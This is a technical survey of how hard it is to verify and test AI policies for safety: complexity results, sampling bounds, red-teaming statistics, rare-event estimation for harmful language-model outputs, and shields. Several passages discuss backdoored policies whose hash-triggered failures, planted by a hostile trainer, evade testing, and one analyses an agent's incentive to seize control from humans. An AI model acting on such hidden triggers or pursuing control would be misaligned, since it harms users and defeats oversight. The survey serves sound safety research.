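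A corrected argument does give hardness at higher tolerances. It uses a policy that fails on exactly the permitted share of inputs, and also on any other input that satisfies a given formula. The policy stays within the limit if and only if no other input satisfies the formula. But the hard part is then detecting a single failure beyond the limit, when the limit might permit a billion. An inspector who only has to distinguish a failure rate of one in a billion from two in a billion can use random tests.

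Yao anticipates the objection that worst-case results may not matter in practice, and replies that a capable AI system will search for edge cases. This reply confuses the worst case over inputs with the worst case over policies and environments. An opponent that searches for bad inputs is a good reason to require safety on every input, which the definition of a safe policy already does. Completeness concerns the second worst case, and a clever opponent doesn't make a simple policy hard to check. In the two-round game, for example, the policy that plays 1 and then copies y1 has a one-line proof of safety against every adversary. A hostile trainer, however, can deliberately create hard cases.

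A theorem in Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita's *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* states that if P differs from PSPACE, some safety specifications have no subexponential verification procedure, even for a fixed finite environment. This doesn't follow, because as far as anyone knows, P and PSPACE could differ even if every problem in PSPACE had an algorithm that took n^(log n) steps. The conclusion would need a stronger hypothesis, something like ETH for quantified formulas, which the October algorithms neither support nor refute.

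The theorem also assumes that specifications are written in partial fixed-point logic, a very expressive language whose properties can be PSPACE-hard to check even when the input lists the whole environment. The paper argues that self-modifying systems require this logic. But least fixed-point logic, a much weaker language that the paper equates with P, can express whether a run can reach a bad state. So when the environment is listed in full, the hardness comes from specifications that require more than avoiding bad states.

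The same paper uses chess to illustrate intractability in a finite world, and equates finding an efficient supervising algorithm for the game with settling whether P equals PSPACE. A fast program for the ordinary 8 × 8 board would not settle that question, because completeness describes how difficulty grows with board size and sets no minimum difficulty for any one size. For example, checkers on N × N boards is EXPTIME-complete, yet Jonathan Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play on the standard board ends in a draw.

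A weaker conclusion of the paper does hold. If P differs from PSPACE, no verifier for these specifications can be sound (it never passes an unsafe system), complete (it passes every safe one) and polynomial-time. The paper calls this a trilemma, but giving up soundness is more dangerous than giving up completeness, because a sound but incomplete verifier only rejects some safe systems, as compilers reject some programs that would have run correctly.

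Denis Saklakov's *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* examines incentives instead of behaviour, specifically whether an agent would gain more reward by seizing control from humans than by cooperating. It argues that checking this may be as hard as solving the agent's planning problem, partly on the grounds that planning is P-complete when the input lists every state. But P-complete problems have polynomial-time algorithms, so the PSPACE-completeness result that the paper cites for agents with partial observation is better evidence that the check is hard.

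Even then, checking whether an agent has an incentive to seize control doesn't require an exact solution. Suppose an agent in Saklakov's model earns 1 unit of reward per step, values each step at 99 percent of the one before and faces a 1 percent chance of shutdown per step. It expects about 50.25 units if it cooperates and 99 units minus a one-time cost C if it seizes control, so it prefers to cooperate if C exceeds 48.75. If the environment is too large to analyze but every reward lies between 0 and 1, seizing control is worth at most 99 − C and cooperating is worth at least 0. The agent then has no incentive to seize control if C exceeds 99, whatever the environment contains. Saklakov acknowledges that conservative conditions of this kind can help.

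A more basic obstacle with a learned agent is that nobody may know what reward it pursues. An agent also may not follow the best plan for its reward. If finding that plan is intractable for the inspector, it may be intractable for the agent too.

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) claims a limit that no amount of computing power could remove. An interaction x consists of an input, the system's output and the rules the output must satisfy, and its Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. Hasan proves that for any sound formal theory and all sufficiently large n, the theory can't prove any statement of the form "x complies, and K(x) is greater than n". From this, Hasan infers that no fixed verifier can certify all compliant interactions of high complexity.

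But a verifier doesn't need to prove "K(x) is greater than n", which is the part of the statement that Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 to be unprovable. Suppose the rules require the output to equal the input, and the input is a million random bits. The interaction almost certainly has high complexity, but a program can certify that it complies by comparing the two strings bit by bit. Whenever a program can decide compliance, every true statement of the form "x complies" can be proved in a suitable theory by working through the program's steps. Hasan recommends attaching a proof of compliance to each interaction, but some of these proofs could not exist if the inference were right.

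### Choosing a policy that can be checked

The most important reply to these arguments is that a developer can choose which policy to check. Completeness implies that, if P differs from NP, every sound polynomial-time checker fails to certify some safe policies. But the developer needs only one safe policy that does its task well enough and that the checker can certify. Similarly, no algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, but a programmer who needs a loop to stop can write one that counts down from 100.

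Yao accepts part of this reply, suggesting limits on the expressive power of AI systems as one way to keep verification feasible. But Yao measures capability by what an architecture can represent, and an architecture that can represent hard policies can also represent easy ones. For example, even the largest network is trivial to check if its last layer's weights are all zero. So an expressive architecture doesn't by itself make the trained policy hard to verify.

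A developer can't always choose a policy that is easy to prove safe. If the only available action is to wait, there is only one policy, and the environment may make its safety hard to prove. Having more actions doesn't always help. Suppose every environment with a safe policy had one with a short description and a short, quickly checkable proof of safety. One could then solve the synthesis problem by guessing the policy and proof and checking them, which would put synthesis in NP and make NP equal to PSPACE. If those classes differ, as most theorists believe, some environments have safe policies but none with both a short description and such a proof. To get one, the developer would have to change the environment.

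A more practical worry is that the useful policies may not be checkable. Some evidence supports this. Vinzent and colleagues proved 8-puzzle policies safe from thousands of groups of start states, but those policies never solved the puzzle. The most capable systems are language models, and no verifier can handle one acting over many steps. If a checkable system performs much worse, its developer may lose customers to competitors who skip the check.

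Jain and colleagues' decision trees give some reason for hope, because they did about as well as neural networks and were far faster to verify, though only on small planning tasks. A better reason is that a complicated, useful policy can be safe for a simple reason. For example, a network of any size can plan a warehouse robot's route if a short program cuts the motors whenever a person comes too close. The safety proof then covers the program, the sensors and the brakes.

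This separation works when a simple rule can identify a safe action at every moment. The separation is much harder to achieve for an agent that writes software or gives advice, because the harm may depend on what the software does or how a reader understands the advice. A developer can let the agent run only programs that come with proofs, but nobody has a comparable rule for advice.

No theorem shows that useful policies are uncheckable. To prove one, somebody would have to define usefulness and show that checking the safety of every useful policy is as hard as deciding an arbitrary formula. A developer who trains a policy first and checks it afterwards has to verify whatever the training produces, which may be a hard case. The developer could instead choose the form of the safety proof first and search only among policies that have such a proof, but might find that none of them is good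 enough.

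## What testing and sampling can establish

A developer who has no proof of safety can still run the policy many times and count the failures. Unlike verification, this can only show that failures are rare among runs like the ones tested. But if the developer knows how the environment's choices are distributed and can accept a small failure rate, they can use sampling to check reliably whether the policy stays within that rate, however large the policy is.

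### How many tests a small failure rate requires

Suppose a policy fails on a random run with probability at least ε. The chance that n independent runs all succeed is then at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which is below e^(−εn). To keep this chance below δ, it is enough to take

n ≥ ln(1/δ)/ε

For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and ln(1/δ) is about 3. This gives statisticians' "rule of three", by which n tests without a failure rule out failure rates above about 3/n. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies it to safety tests of language models. The numbers grow in proportion to 1/ε:

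| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |
| 1 in a billion | about 3 billion |

If each run takes an hour, 100 machines finish 3,000 runs in 30 hours, but they would need about 3,400 years for 3 billion.

The number of tests needed doesn't depend on the size of the network, the size of the environment or the horizon, which only affect how long each run takes. So if a policy is either safe or fails at a rate of at least ε, a randomized algorithm can tell which in polynomial time, as long as 1/ε is at most polynomial in the input size. The gap between zero and ε makes this easy, but deciding whether the failure rate is above or below an exact threshold is PP-complete.

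A single failure proves a policy unsafe under the strict definition of safety, but it can count in the policy's favour when some failures are tolerated. Kaur considers 520 tests designed to distinguish a failure rate of 1 percent from one of 0.5 percent. One failure in 520 favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly seven, because a 1 percent rate would produce about five failures on average.

### What the count takes for granted

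The formula requires independent tests, but developers often write test prompts as variations on a few templates, and a model that handles one variation well tends to handle the others well. Kaur uses a standard correction for this. If each template has 25 variations and the correlation between their results is 0.1, then 1,000 prompts provide only as much information as about 294 independent ones.

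The tests must also come from the distribution that the policy will face. Passing every test from one distribution doesn't limit the failure rate on another, which may concentrate on inputs that the first almost never produces. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. But most of the queries were ordinary, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test prompts represent real attacks.

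Complete successes on dangerous tasks with several steps are too rare to observe, so *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests that start an agent at each milestone of a task. Suppose an agent fails all ten attempts at each of four milestones. If its success rate were the same at every milestone, the 40 failures would rule out rates above 8.8 percent at 97.5 percent confidence, since 0.912⁴⁰ is about 0.025. The probability of four successes in a row would then be at most 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600.

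The number of attempts this covers depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If every failure sends it back to the start, it needs four successes in a row. Such a streak could begin at 166 points in a campaign of 169 attempts, so the agent has at most a 1 percent chance of completing the task. If the agent keeps the milestones it has passed, the same record supports the 1 percent limit for only 10 attempts.

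The calculation also assumes that, whatever has happened earlier, the agent's chance of completing each milestone is no higher than the success rate measured in tests. The tests can't confirm this. For example, an agent might choose at random once per campaign, succeeding at everything with probability r and failing at everything otherwise. Separate tests of two milestones would each give a success rate of r, and multiplying these rates would give r² as the probability of completing both. But the agent would complete both with probability r.

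### One unsafe input among a trillion

Suppose a policy receives a 40-bit input and acts unsafely on exactly one of the 2⁴⁰ possibilities, about 1.1 trillion. A billion random tests have about a 0.1 percent chance of finding that input. An adversary who knows the input sends it every time, which raises the policy's failure rate from less than one in a trillion to 100 percent.

About 3.3 trillion random tests would find the unsafe input with 95 percent probability. Testing every input in order takes a third as many tests and is certain to find it. Random testing is therefore a poor way to establish perfect safety, even when exhaustive testing is feasible. A bound on the failure rate implies perfect safety only if it is below the probability of a single input, which is why the tolerance in Yao's theorem permits no errors.

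Some adversaries can influence the inputs but not choose them freely. If attackers can make any input at most c times as likely as it is in the tests, they can raise the failure rate at most c-fold. With c = 100, tests that rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 also rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 under attack. An attacker who can choose any 40-bit input has c = 2⁴⁰. To use this argument, a developer needs some reason to believe c is smaller, such as a filter that limits what outsiders can send.

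### Red-teaming as a search for a failing run

In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a system fail. Any failing run they find is an NP certificate that the policy is unsafe. A search that finds no failing run proves safety only if it covered every possible run or excluded the rest by a valid argument, as neural-network verifiers do with bounds.

An incomplete search that finds no failure is still some evidence that a policy is safe. Suppose a red team would find a failure in an unsafe policy with probability q. A safe policy has no failures to find, so a search that finds none multiplies the odds that the policy is unsafe by 1 − q. Starting from even odds, this lowers the probability that the policy is unsafe to 9 percent if q = 0.9, but only to 49.7 percent if q = 0.01.

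Kaur points out that evaluators need a positive control to estimate q, such as a model known to have the dangerous capability, and that laboratories almost never report how often their procedures succeed on one. Kaur also warns against counting each prompt in an adaptive attack as a separate trial. An expert who sends 100 prompts, each based on the last reply, has run one trial. An independent trial requires starting again with a different expert or random seed.

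The estimate of q also depends on the control, because a value that holds for one kind of failure need not hold for another. A red team may find 90 percent of the failures that its colleagues have planted and still have almost no chance of catching a policy that misbehaves only when a hash of its input equals a stored number. Because verification is coNP-complete, no efficient search can find a failing run in every unsafe policy unless NP-complete problems have efficient algorithms.

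### Estimating the probability of rare failures

A language model usually chooses its output partly at random, so it may refuse a request thousands of times and then comply. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to five models without trying to trick them. When Llama-3.1-8B gave its most likely answer, 1.6 percent of the requests produced a harmful output. With 10,000 randomly sampled answers per request, 74.0 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful output.

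Plain sampling takes a very large number of samples to measure failures this rare, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful outputs more likely, sample from the altered model, and weight each output by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one. Suppose a harmful output has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the original model and 1 in 10 under the altered one. Among 500 samples from the altered model, about 50 are harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000 of a failure. The estimate is 0.05/500, or 1 in 10,000, which matches the original probability. With plain sampling, 500 samples would most likely include no harmful outputs. In their experiments, importance sampling needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling.

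In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to much rarer events by training a copy of the model to produce them. At a probability of one in a billion, plain sampling needs about 10¹¹ runs to measure the rate with a standard error of 10 percent. They tested 319 events on GPT-2 Small and the 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma-2. They chose events for which they could calculate accurate reference values, mostly the appearance of a particular token.

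For 60 GPT-2 events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, 128 samples from the trained copy typically gave estimates within a factor of 15 of the true probability in 95 percent of repetitions. Across the 80 rarest single-token cases on both models, the method reduced computation by a median factor of 5,670, even counting the computation used for training. The reductions were much smaller for combinations. When three tokens had to appear in any order, the method reduced computation by at most a factor of 11, and for the most common combination it used about 146 times as much computation as plain sampling.

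Another approach breaks one rare event into a chain of more common ones. If each of nine stages has a probability of 1 in 10 given the stage before, the whole chain has a probability of one in a billion, and a sampler can estimate each stage from a modest number of cases. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) apply this to the internal activations of small transformers given random inputs. They report that methods which search the inputs directly often find no input that triggers the rarest events, and so estimate their probability as zero. Their method avoids many of these zeros, but it samples from a fitted model of the activations, so its accuracy depends on how well that model fits. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model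 and shift effort towards partial outputs that seem likely to end in failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast failures on untested queries by measuring how likely each test query is to produce a bad output and extrapolating from the ten highest probabilities. They used 900 queries to forecast the risk of misuse at 90,000 queries, and 86 percent of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the test queries and that attackers don't adapt to the model.

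All these methods need some sign that a failure is getting closer. Yang and colleagues, for example, train on the probability of the target token, which changes gradually even when the token never appears. A policy with a hash trigger gives no such sign. An importance sampler can also sample one way of failing thoroughly and miss another, so its results may look stable even though the estimate is far too low.

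A better estimator cannot remove this problem entirely. A fast method that could estimate every policy's failure rate to within a factor of ten could distinguish a rate of zero from a rate of 2⁻ⁿ, and so could be used to solve 3-SAT.

### Nayebi's proposition about finite horizons

Proposition 5 in Nayebi's paper on corrigibility, which conflicts with the coNP-hardness of verification, places the problem of checking safety over a finite horizon in BPP, the class of problems that a randomized polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly with a probability of at least 2/3 on every input. Its assumptions are:

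- The input is an encoded agent and environment, and the number of steps to inspect is polynomial.
- The environment behaves randomly, with no adversary choosing its moves.
- The agent counts as safe only if the probability of a violation within the horizon is exactly zero.
- The inspector sees the result of each run only after a privacy mechanism has added random noise to it.

The parameters ε and δ in the proposition concern privacy and the confidence of the estimate. Neither is a tolerated failure rate.

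The procedure in the proof simulates a number of runs proportional to ln(2/δ)/ε², averages the noisy results, and classifies the agent as safe if the average is below 1/4. But an agent that commits a violation in 10 percent of runs has an expected average of 0.1, so with enough runs it usually passes, and adding more runs makes this error more likely. The proof also allows the average to be off by up to 1/2, which is too loose for a cutoff of 1/4, although more runs would fix this second problem.

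After that repair, the algorithm can distinguish a violation probability of zero from one of at least 1/2. With more runs and a lower cutoff, it can distinguish zero from any rate η for which 1/η is polynomial. This corrected result is consistent with the coNP-completeness of verification because it excludes policies with failure rates between zero and η. The original statement conflicts with coNP-completeness because it includes those policies. The proposition also claims that the problem has statistical zero-knowledge proofs, but that claim relies on the same algorithm, so it fails too.

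The privacy requirement also increases the number of runs the test needs. Without noise, a single violation proves that the rate is above zero, and about 3,000 runs without a violation rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000. Once noise is added, the inspector can't tell whether any particular run contained a violation. Even at ε = 1, the weakest privacy setting the proposition allows, distinguishing a rate of zero from a rate of 1 in 1,000 with a 5 percent chance of error either way takes about 22 million runs.

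Nayebi concludes that safety checks are tractable over the horizons used in red-team evaluations. This is true in a random environment when the failure rate is not too small, but not against an adversary.

### Adversaries with limited computing power

If a policy fails only on messages that hash to a randomly chosen 256-bit value, and the hash function has no weakness, an attacker has to try about 10⁷⁷ messages to find one, which is more than any real attacker can try. The policy is unsafe by the strict definition, but the failure is harmless in practice as long as nobody knows such a message.

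Verification remains coNP-complete even when the adversary's running time is limited. If a 32-byte message triggers the failure, some program prints those 32 bytes almost instantly, so a policy that is safe against every fast program is safe against every adversary. The protection comes from attackers not knowing which program to write, and a time limit alone doesn't capture that. For this reason, cryptographers choose a secret at random and require that every feasible attack on it succeed with only a tiny probability.

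In synthesis, limits on the adversary's computing power can matter even without a secret. In the game about a very long computation, the adversary defeats a false claim by repeatedly disputing a false half. An adversary that can't work out which half is false may lose where a perfect player would win. Against such an adversary, an agent may survive in an environment where no policy is safe in the strict sense.

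*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* (2019) constructs learning problems in which computational hardness protects a classifier from attackers with limited computing power. It also proves that any nontrivial protection of this kind requires some computationally hard problem. The construction adds the hardness by modifying a natural learning problem, and the paper leaves open whether the same protection is possible for natural problems such as image classification.

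The coNP-completeness of verification does not by itself provide such protection. It suggests that some failures are hard to find, but a particular policy's failures may be easy to find. Angell and colleagues found harmful outputs that could be elicited just by repeating requests, without any search.

Someone who planted a failure can trigger it even if it is hard for others to find. For example, a hostile trainer can choose a trigger message first and then store its hash in the policy. Once anyone has found or leaked a trigger, other attackers can use it against every copy of the model with almost no effort.

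Attackers may also get help from a more powerful system. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) models a defender and an attacker who both have limited computing power and can both read advice from a stronger AI. In one of its games, the defender divides resources of different strengths between two targets, and the attacker strikes one of them. The attacker's best strategy depends on whether the resources can be split into two equally strong groups, which is an NP-complete problem. If such a split exists, the defender's best strategy uses it, so advice that reveals this strategy also solves the attacker's problem. The AI can help the defender without helping the attacker if it can advise the defender privately.

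A red team with at least as much computing power and information as the likely attackers can measure how hard the failures are to find. Each independent campaign counts as one test, so the rule for failure-free tests applies. If none of 30 campaigns finds a failure, the chance that a similar campaign would find one is below about 10 percent, at 95 percent confidence. But if the chance were just under 10 percent and 100 attackers each ran such a campaign, at least one would almost certainly succeed.

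## How safe policies are constructed in practice

A developer can also start from the environment and compute which actions are safe, instead of searching an existing policy for failures. For an explicit environment, a simple algorithm computes them in time proportional to the number of transitions. For succinct environments, practical tools are designed to find the same actions without listing the states.

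### Working backwards from the bad states

Suppose a delivery robot has four ordinary states and one bad state, "fallen":

| State | Action | States that may follow |
|---|---|---|
| dock | wait | dock |
| dock | north | corridor |
| dock | east | corridor or ramp |
| corridor | back | dock |
| corridor | on | ledge |
| ramp | up | ledge |
| ramp | down | dock or ledge |
| ledge | stay | ledge or fallen |
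| ledge | retreat | ramp or fallen |

The algorithm keeps a list of unsafe states, which at first contains only the bad ones. It processes the listed states one at a time. For each, it finds every transition into that state and removes the action that can cause it. When a state has no actions left, the algorithm adds it to the list.

Both actions on the ledge can lead to "fallen", so the algorithm crosses them out and adds the ledge to the list. It then crosses out "on" in the corridor and both actions on the ramp, since all three can lead to the ledge. The ramp now has no actions left, so the algorithm adds it to the list and crosses out "east" at the dock, which can lead to the ramp. The dock and the corridor each still have at least one action, so the algorithm stops. The robot may wait or go north at the dock, and it must turn back in the corridor.

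Every unlisted state has an action whose possible outcomes are all unlisted, so the agent can remain in unlisted states forever. From a listed state, every action has an outcome that was listed earlier, and the adversary can reach a bad state by always picking such an outcome. When runs have no length limit, a policy is therefore safe exactly when none of its runs uses a crossed-out action. The algorithm finds all the safe policies at once but does not choose among them.

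*Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (Schmalz and Jain, 2026) describes a version of this method called Prop-U and proves that it runs in time at most proportional to the number of transitions. Each state joins the list at most once, so the algorithm examines each transition at most once. A counter for each state records how many actions remain. In the robot's environment, Prop-U examines 8 of the 13 transitions.

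### Diagrams and formulas in place of lists

In a succinct environment, even the set of bad states may be too large to list. A condition such as "x is less than y" takes a few characters to write but can cover nearly half of all states. Schmalz and Jain's planning tasks had up to 80 whole-number variables with values up to 70, which allows about 10¹⁴⁸ combinations. On these tasks, Prop-U ran out of memory while listing the bad states, before it took its first step backwards.

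Symbolic methods store a set of states as a formula or a diagram. A binary decision diagram is a flowchart that tests the state's bits in a fixed order, with identical parts merged. Suppose a state is bad if a robot and a person are in the same place, and each position takes 30 bits. If the diagram tests the first bit of both positions, then the second bit of both, and so on, it needs 92 nodes. If it tests all the robot's bits before any of the person's, it needs a separate path for each possible robot position, and about 3.2 billion nodes in total.

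The backward algorithm works on diagrams too. From the diagram for the current unsafe set, it computes a diagram of the states in which every available action has an outcome in that set. One such operation covers all states together, and the algorithm stops when the diagram no longer changes. But the diagrams may grow at each step, and nobody knows an order of tests that keeps them small in general. On Schmalz and Jain's tasks, they grew too large for memory after a few steps. (The formula in the paper's pseudocode would also miss some unsafe states, because it requires every action to be available in a state before it counts that state as unsafe.)

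Other tools use satisfiability (SAT) solvers. Such a tool can propose a set of states in which the agent might stay forever, then use the solver to look for a state in the set from which the adversary can force the agent out. Each state found rules out part of the set, and the tool tries again. This works well when a few constraints are enough to describe a safe set.

Solvers for quantified formulas can search for a small policy directly by checking whether a machine with at most k memory states satisfies a specification. Peyrer and Pulina received 115 formulas of this kind, of which solvers settled 80. The 40 formulas that Peyrer and Pulina selected for a competition averaged about 62,000 variables each, only five of them "for every" variables. Solvers also settled 215 of 386 formulas in a more compact format, which lists the variables that each "there is" variable may depend on. This format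 raises the complexity of the general problem from PSPACE to NEXP.

A policy needs memory when some information is hidden. Verena, a prototype tool from *Solving Partially Observable Safety Games via Symbolic Memory Abstractions* (2026), explores the sets of states the agent might be in, given its observations. It then produces a policy as a finite list of cases, each with a condition on the memory and an action. A second list of cases specifies how to update the memory.

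### The reactive synthesis competition

Tools that construct policies from specifications have competed every year since 2014 in SYNTCOMP, the reactive synthesis competition. One of its tracks consists of safety games given as circuits, with no limit on the length of runs, which makes the general problem EXPTIME-complete. *The 4th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2017)* (2017) reports how many of 234 such games each tool could decide on a single processor core:

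| Tool | Main method | Games decided | Decided by no other tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple BDD Solver | decision diagrams | 171 | 0 |
| SafetySynth | decision diagrams | 165 | 1 |
| AbsSynthe | decision diagrams | 160 | 3 |
| Demiurge | SAT | 127 | 11 |
| TermiteSAT | SAT | 101 | 6 |

The SAT tools decided fewer games, but they decided some that no other tool did. A parallel version of TermiteSAT that ran alongside a decision-diagram algorithm decided the most games, 186 (79 percent). There were 15 games that no tool could decide. Producing a policy was harder than deciding whether one exists. On one core, no tool solved more than 155 games when it also had to output a policy that a separate program could confirm.

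*The Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP)* (Jacobs, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) reports that nobody entered a new or updated tool in the safety track between 2019 and 2021. Developers had moved on to specifications in linear temporal logic (LTL), which can also require that something eventually happens, such as every request receiving an answer. Synthesis from LTL is 2-EXPTIME-complete, but the 2021 winner solved 90 percent of that year's 942 specifications, which had a median length of 896 characters and up to 70 input signals and 64 outputs.

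The winner in 2025, ltlsynt, solved 1,297 of 1,586 specifications (82 percent), with an hour and 160 GB of memory for each. *Natural Synthesis* (2026) gave the same specifications to two reasoning language models. A typical task is to design a circuit that signals when all 27 clients have finished. The model writes either such a circuit or, if it concludes that none exists, a circuit for the adversary that defeats every design. A conventional checker then tries to prove the circuit correct, and if it finds a failing run, the model gets that run and tries again.

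| Method | Solved at the first attempt | After two rounds of feedback |
|---|---|---|
| ltlsynt | 1,297 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1,193 | 1,355 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1,392 | 1,467 |

The solutions are as trustworthy as those of the older tools, because the checker accepts only circuits it can prove correct. Checking a circuit against an LTL specification is PSPACE-complete, which is well below the 2-EXPTIME complexity of synthesis, so a model that guesses well can avoid most of the computation. This works only when the circuit is short enough for the model to write out, and the results suggest that most circuits in this collection are. However, the collection is public, so the models may have seen some of the specifications or their solutions in training. *Natural Synthesis* removed names and comments from the specifications, which makes recall harder but doesn't rule it out.

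The models' lead was larger on big versions of the tasks. The best conventional tools solved 19 of 57 families of specifications, each set to the largest size in the competition, and Gemini solved about 38. The models also tried to write a single design for each family that would work at every size, a problem that is undecidable in general. Gemini's designs passed the checker at every size tested for about 38 of the 57 families, but this doesn't prove that they work at larger sizes.

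### Searching forward from a single state

The backward algorithm classifies every state, including those the agent will never visit, but someone investigating a particular failure may need to know about only a few. Suppose a learned policy crashes after 30 steps. At some point in that run, it moved from a state where it could still have stayed safe to one where it couldn't, and the decision that caused this move is the one to repair. To find that decision, the investigator has to determine whether any safe policy exists from states along the run.

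TarjanSafe, which a team including Jain published in 2025, searches forward from a given state. It picks an action, explores every outcome and backs up to try another action if any outcome is unsafe. If an outcome returns to a state on the current path, the search provisionally accepts it, because a loop that never reaches a bad state is safe. In the best case, TarjanSafe picks safe actions on its first try and visits only the states that the resulting policy can reach, however large the rest of the environment is.

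Schmalz and Jain show that TarjanSafe's worst-case running time is exponential even in the number of states. Their example is a chain of d layers with two states each, in which every action may lead to either state of the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start. Every state is safe, but TarjanSafe can't confirm this for any of them until the whole loop is complete, so it explores them again each time it reaches them by another route. With 40 layers there are 82 states but 2⁴⁰ routes, about a trillion. Prop-U would have nothing to do here, because there are no bad states to work back from.

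Their own method, iPI, is a form of policy iteration, which means that it repeatedly tests a policy and repairs it. It works as follows:

1. Put the actions in each state in a fixed order of preference.
2. Explore from the state in question, using the first action in each state that has no outcome known to be unsafe. Visit each state at most once per pass, and provisionally accept any state already visited.
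3. If every action in a state fails, mark the state as unsafe permanently.
4. Start a new pass if the last one marked any new states. Stop when a pass marks none, or when it marks the starting state.

Suppose the delivery robot starts at the dock and prefers "east" there and "on" in the corridor. The first pass marks the ledge as unsafe but accepts the ramp, because it visits the ramp while still exploring the ledge. The second pass finds that both actions on the ramp can lead to the ledge, so it marks the ramp and switches the robot from "east" to "north". The third pass marks nothing new, so the dock is safe.

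The last step of the paper's pseudocode has a small mistake. It starts another pass whenever the search reaches an unsafe state, even one it has already marked, so it would never stop on this example. Starting another pass only when the search marks a new state fixes this.

Each pass takes time at most proportional to the number of transitions, and each pass except the last marks at least one new state. The total running time is therefore at most proportional to the number of states times the number of transitions, which is polynomial in the size of the explicit environment. The best-case running time is as good as TarjanSafe's.

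In the experiments, each method had 12 GB of memory and 15 minutes per state. The states came from runs of neural policies with two hidden layers of 64 units, on tasks such as stacking blocks, delivering packages and balancing a pendulum. iPI classified almost all of them as safe or unsafe within a second, and so did TarjanSafe on most tasks. From safe states, there was often a short loop that avoided all danger, and the searches could usually prove a state unsafe without looking far ahead. The methods differed clearly only on a version of the game Flappy Bird in which a bird circles a track, avoiding obstacles. On that task, TarjanSafe's time on safe states grew exponentially compared with iPI's.

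Schmalz and Jain designed the Flappy Bird task to trigger TarjanSafe's weakness, so it doesn't show how often that weakness matters. The other tasks give better evidence about ordinary planning problems, and a forward search examined a tiny part of their enormous state spaces. Ordering actions by the learned policy's preferences didn't help iPI. The default order was faster because it needed no sorting.

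### Shielding a learned policy

A shield is a program that stands between a policy and its environment and blocks unsafe actions. Roderick Bloem and colleagues introduced shields for hardware and software systems in 2015, and Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues adapted them to learning agents a few years later. The developer runs the backward algorithm on a small model of the environment and stores the actions that the algorithm did not rule out in each state. At run time, the shield passes on the policy's action if it is stored for the current state and otherwise substitutes a stored action.

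In the robot's environment, the shield blocks "east" at the dock and "on" in the corridor, whichever network chooses the robot's actions.

The model can be small because it has to include only the details that matter for safety. For a robot that must not hit people, a model might divide the distance to the nearest person into 100 levels and the robot's speed into 20, which gives 2,000 states. The backward algorithm handles a model of this size in a fraction of a second.

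The guarantee is that no run contains a bad state, whatever the network outputs and whatever the adversary does, provided that:

- the robot starts in a state that the algorithm did not list as unsafe;
- the model includes every outcome that each action can really have;
- every situation that is really bad counts as bad in the model;
- the shield reads the current state correctly and acts before the robot does.

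The proof is by induction on the robot's steps. If the robot is in an unlisted state, the shield allows only actions whose outcomes in the model are all unlisted. The real outcome is one of these, so the next state is also unlisted.

Shielding avoids the coNP-complete problem of verifying the network, but the developer still has to solve the synthesis problem for the model. If the model is too large for a table, a shield could run a forward search before each action to check whether every possible next state is safe. At iPI's speed in the experiments, this might be fast enough for a delivery truck that makes a decision every minute, but a drone that makes 100 decisions a second would need a much faster method.

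### The price of a shield

A shield doesn't affect the robot's reward when the policy would have chosen a permitted action anyway, but it can reduce the reward a lot when it intervenes. Suppose a trip by the eastern route earns 3 units and a trip by the northern route earns 1, and the robot ends up on the ramp by chance once in 1,000 eastern trips. The shield still blocks "east", because it is designed for the case where an adversary decides when the robot ends up on the ramp. This cuts the robot's reward from about 3 units per trip to 1.

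No shield with the same guarantee could allow more actions. The backward algorithm removes an action only if the adversary can exploit it, so every policy that is safe in the model remains available. Much of the restriction may come from the model, however. In a coarse model, the adversary controls every omitted detail, so the shield may block actions that are safe in reality. If the model is too coarse, the starting state ends up on the unsafe list and no shield exists. *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields* (2025) addresses this situation in models with infinitely many states.

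The shield also can't make a policy useful. If the network keeps choosing "on" in the corridor, the shield keeps sending the robot back to the dock, and the robot may go back and forth all day. Training the policy with the shield should help, because the policy can learn which routes the shield allows.

### When the model is wrong

The guarantee can fail if the model omits a single transition. Suppose that "back" in the corridor sometimes makes the robot slip onto the ledge, but the model doesn't include this. The shield then lets the robot go north and forces it to choose "back", which may make it slip. If the model includes the transition, both of the corridor's actions can lead to the ledge, so the corridor is unsafe and the shield blocks "north". The robot can then only wait at the dock, where it is safe but makes no deliveries.

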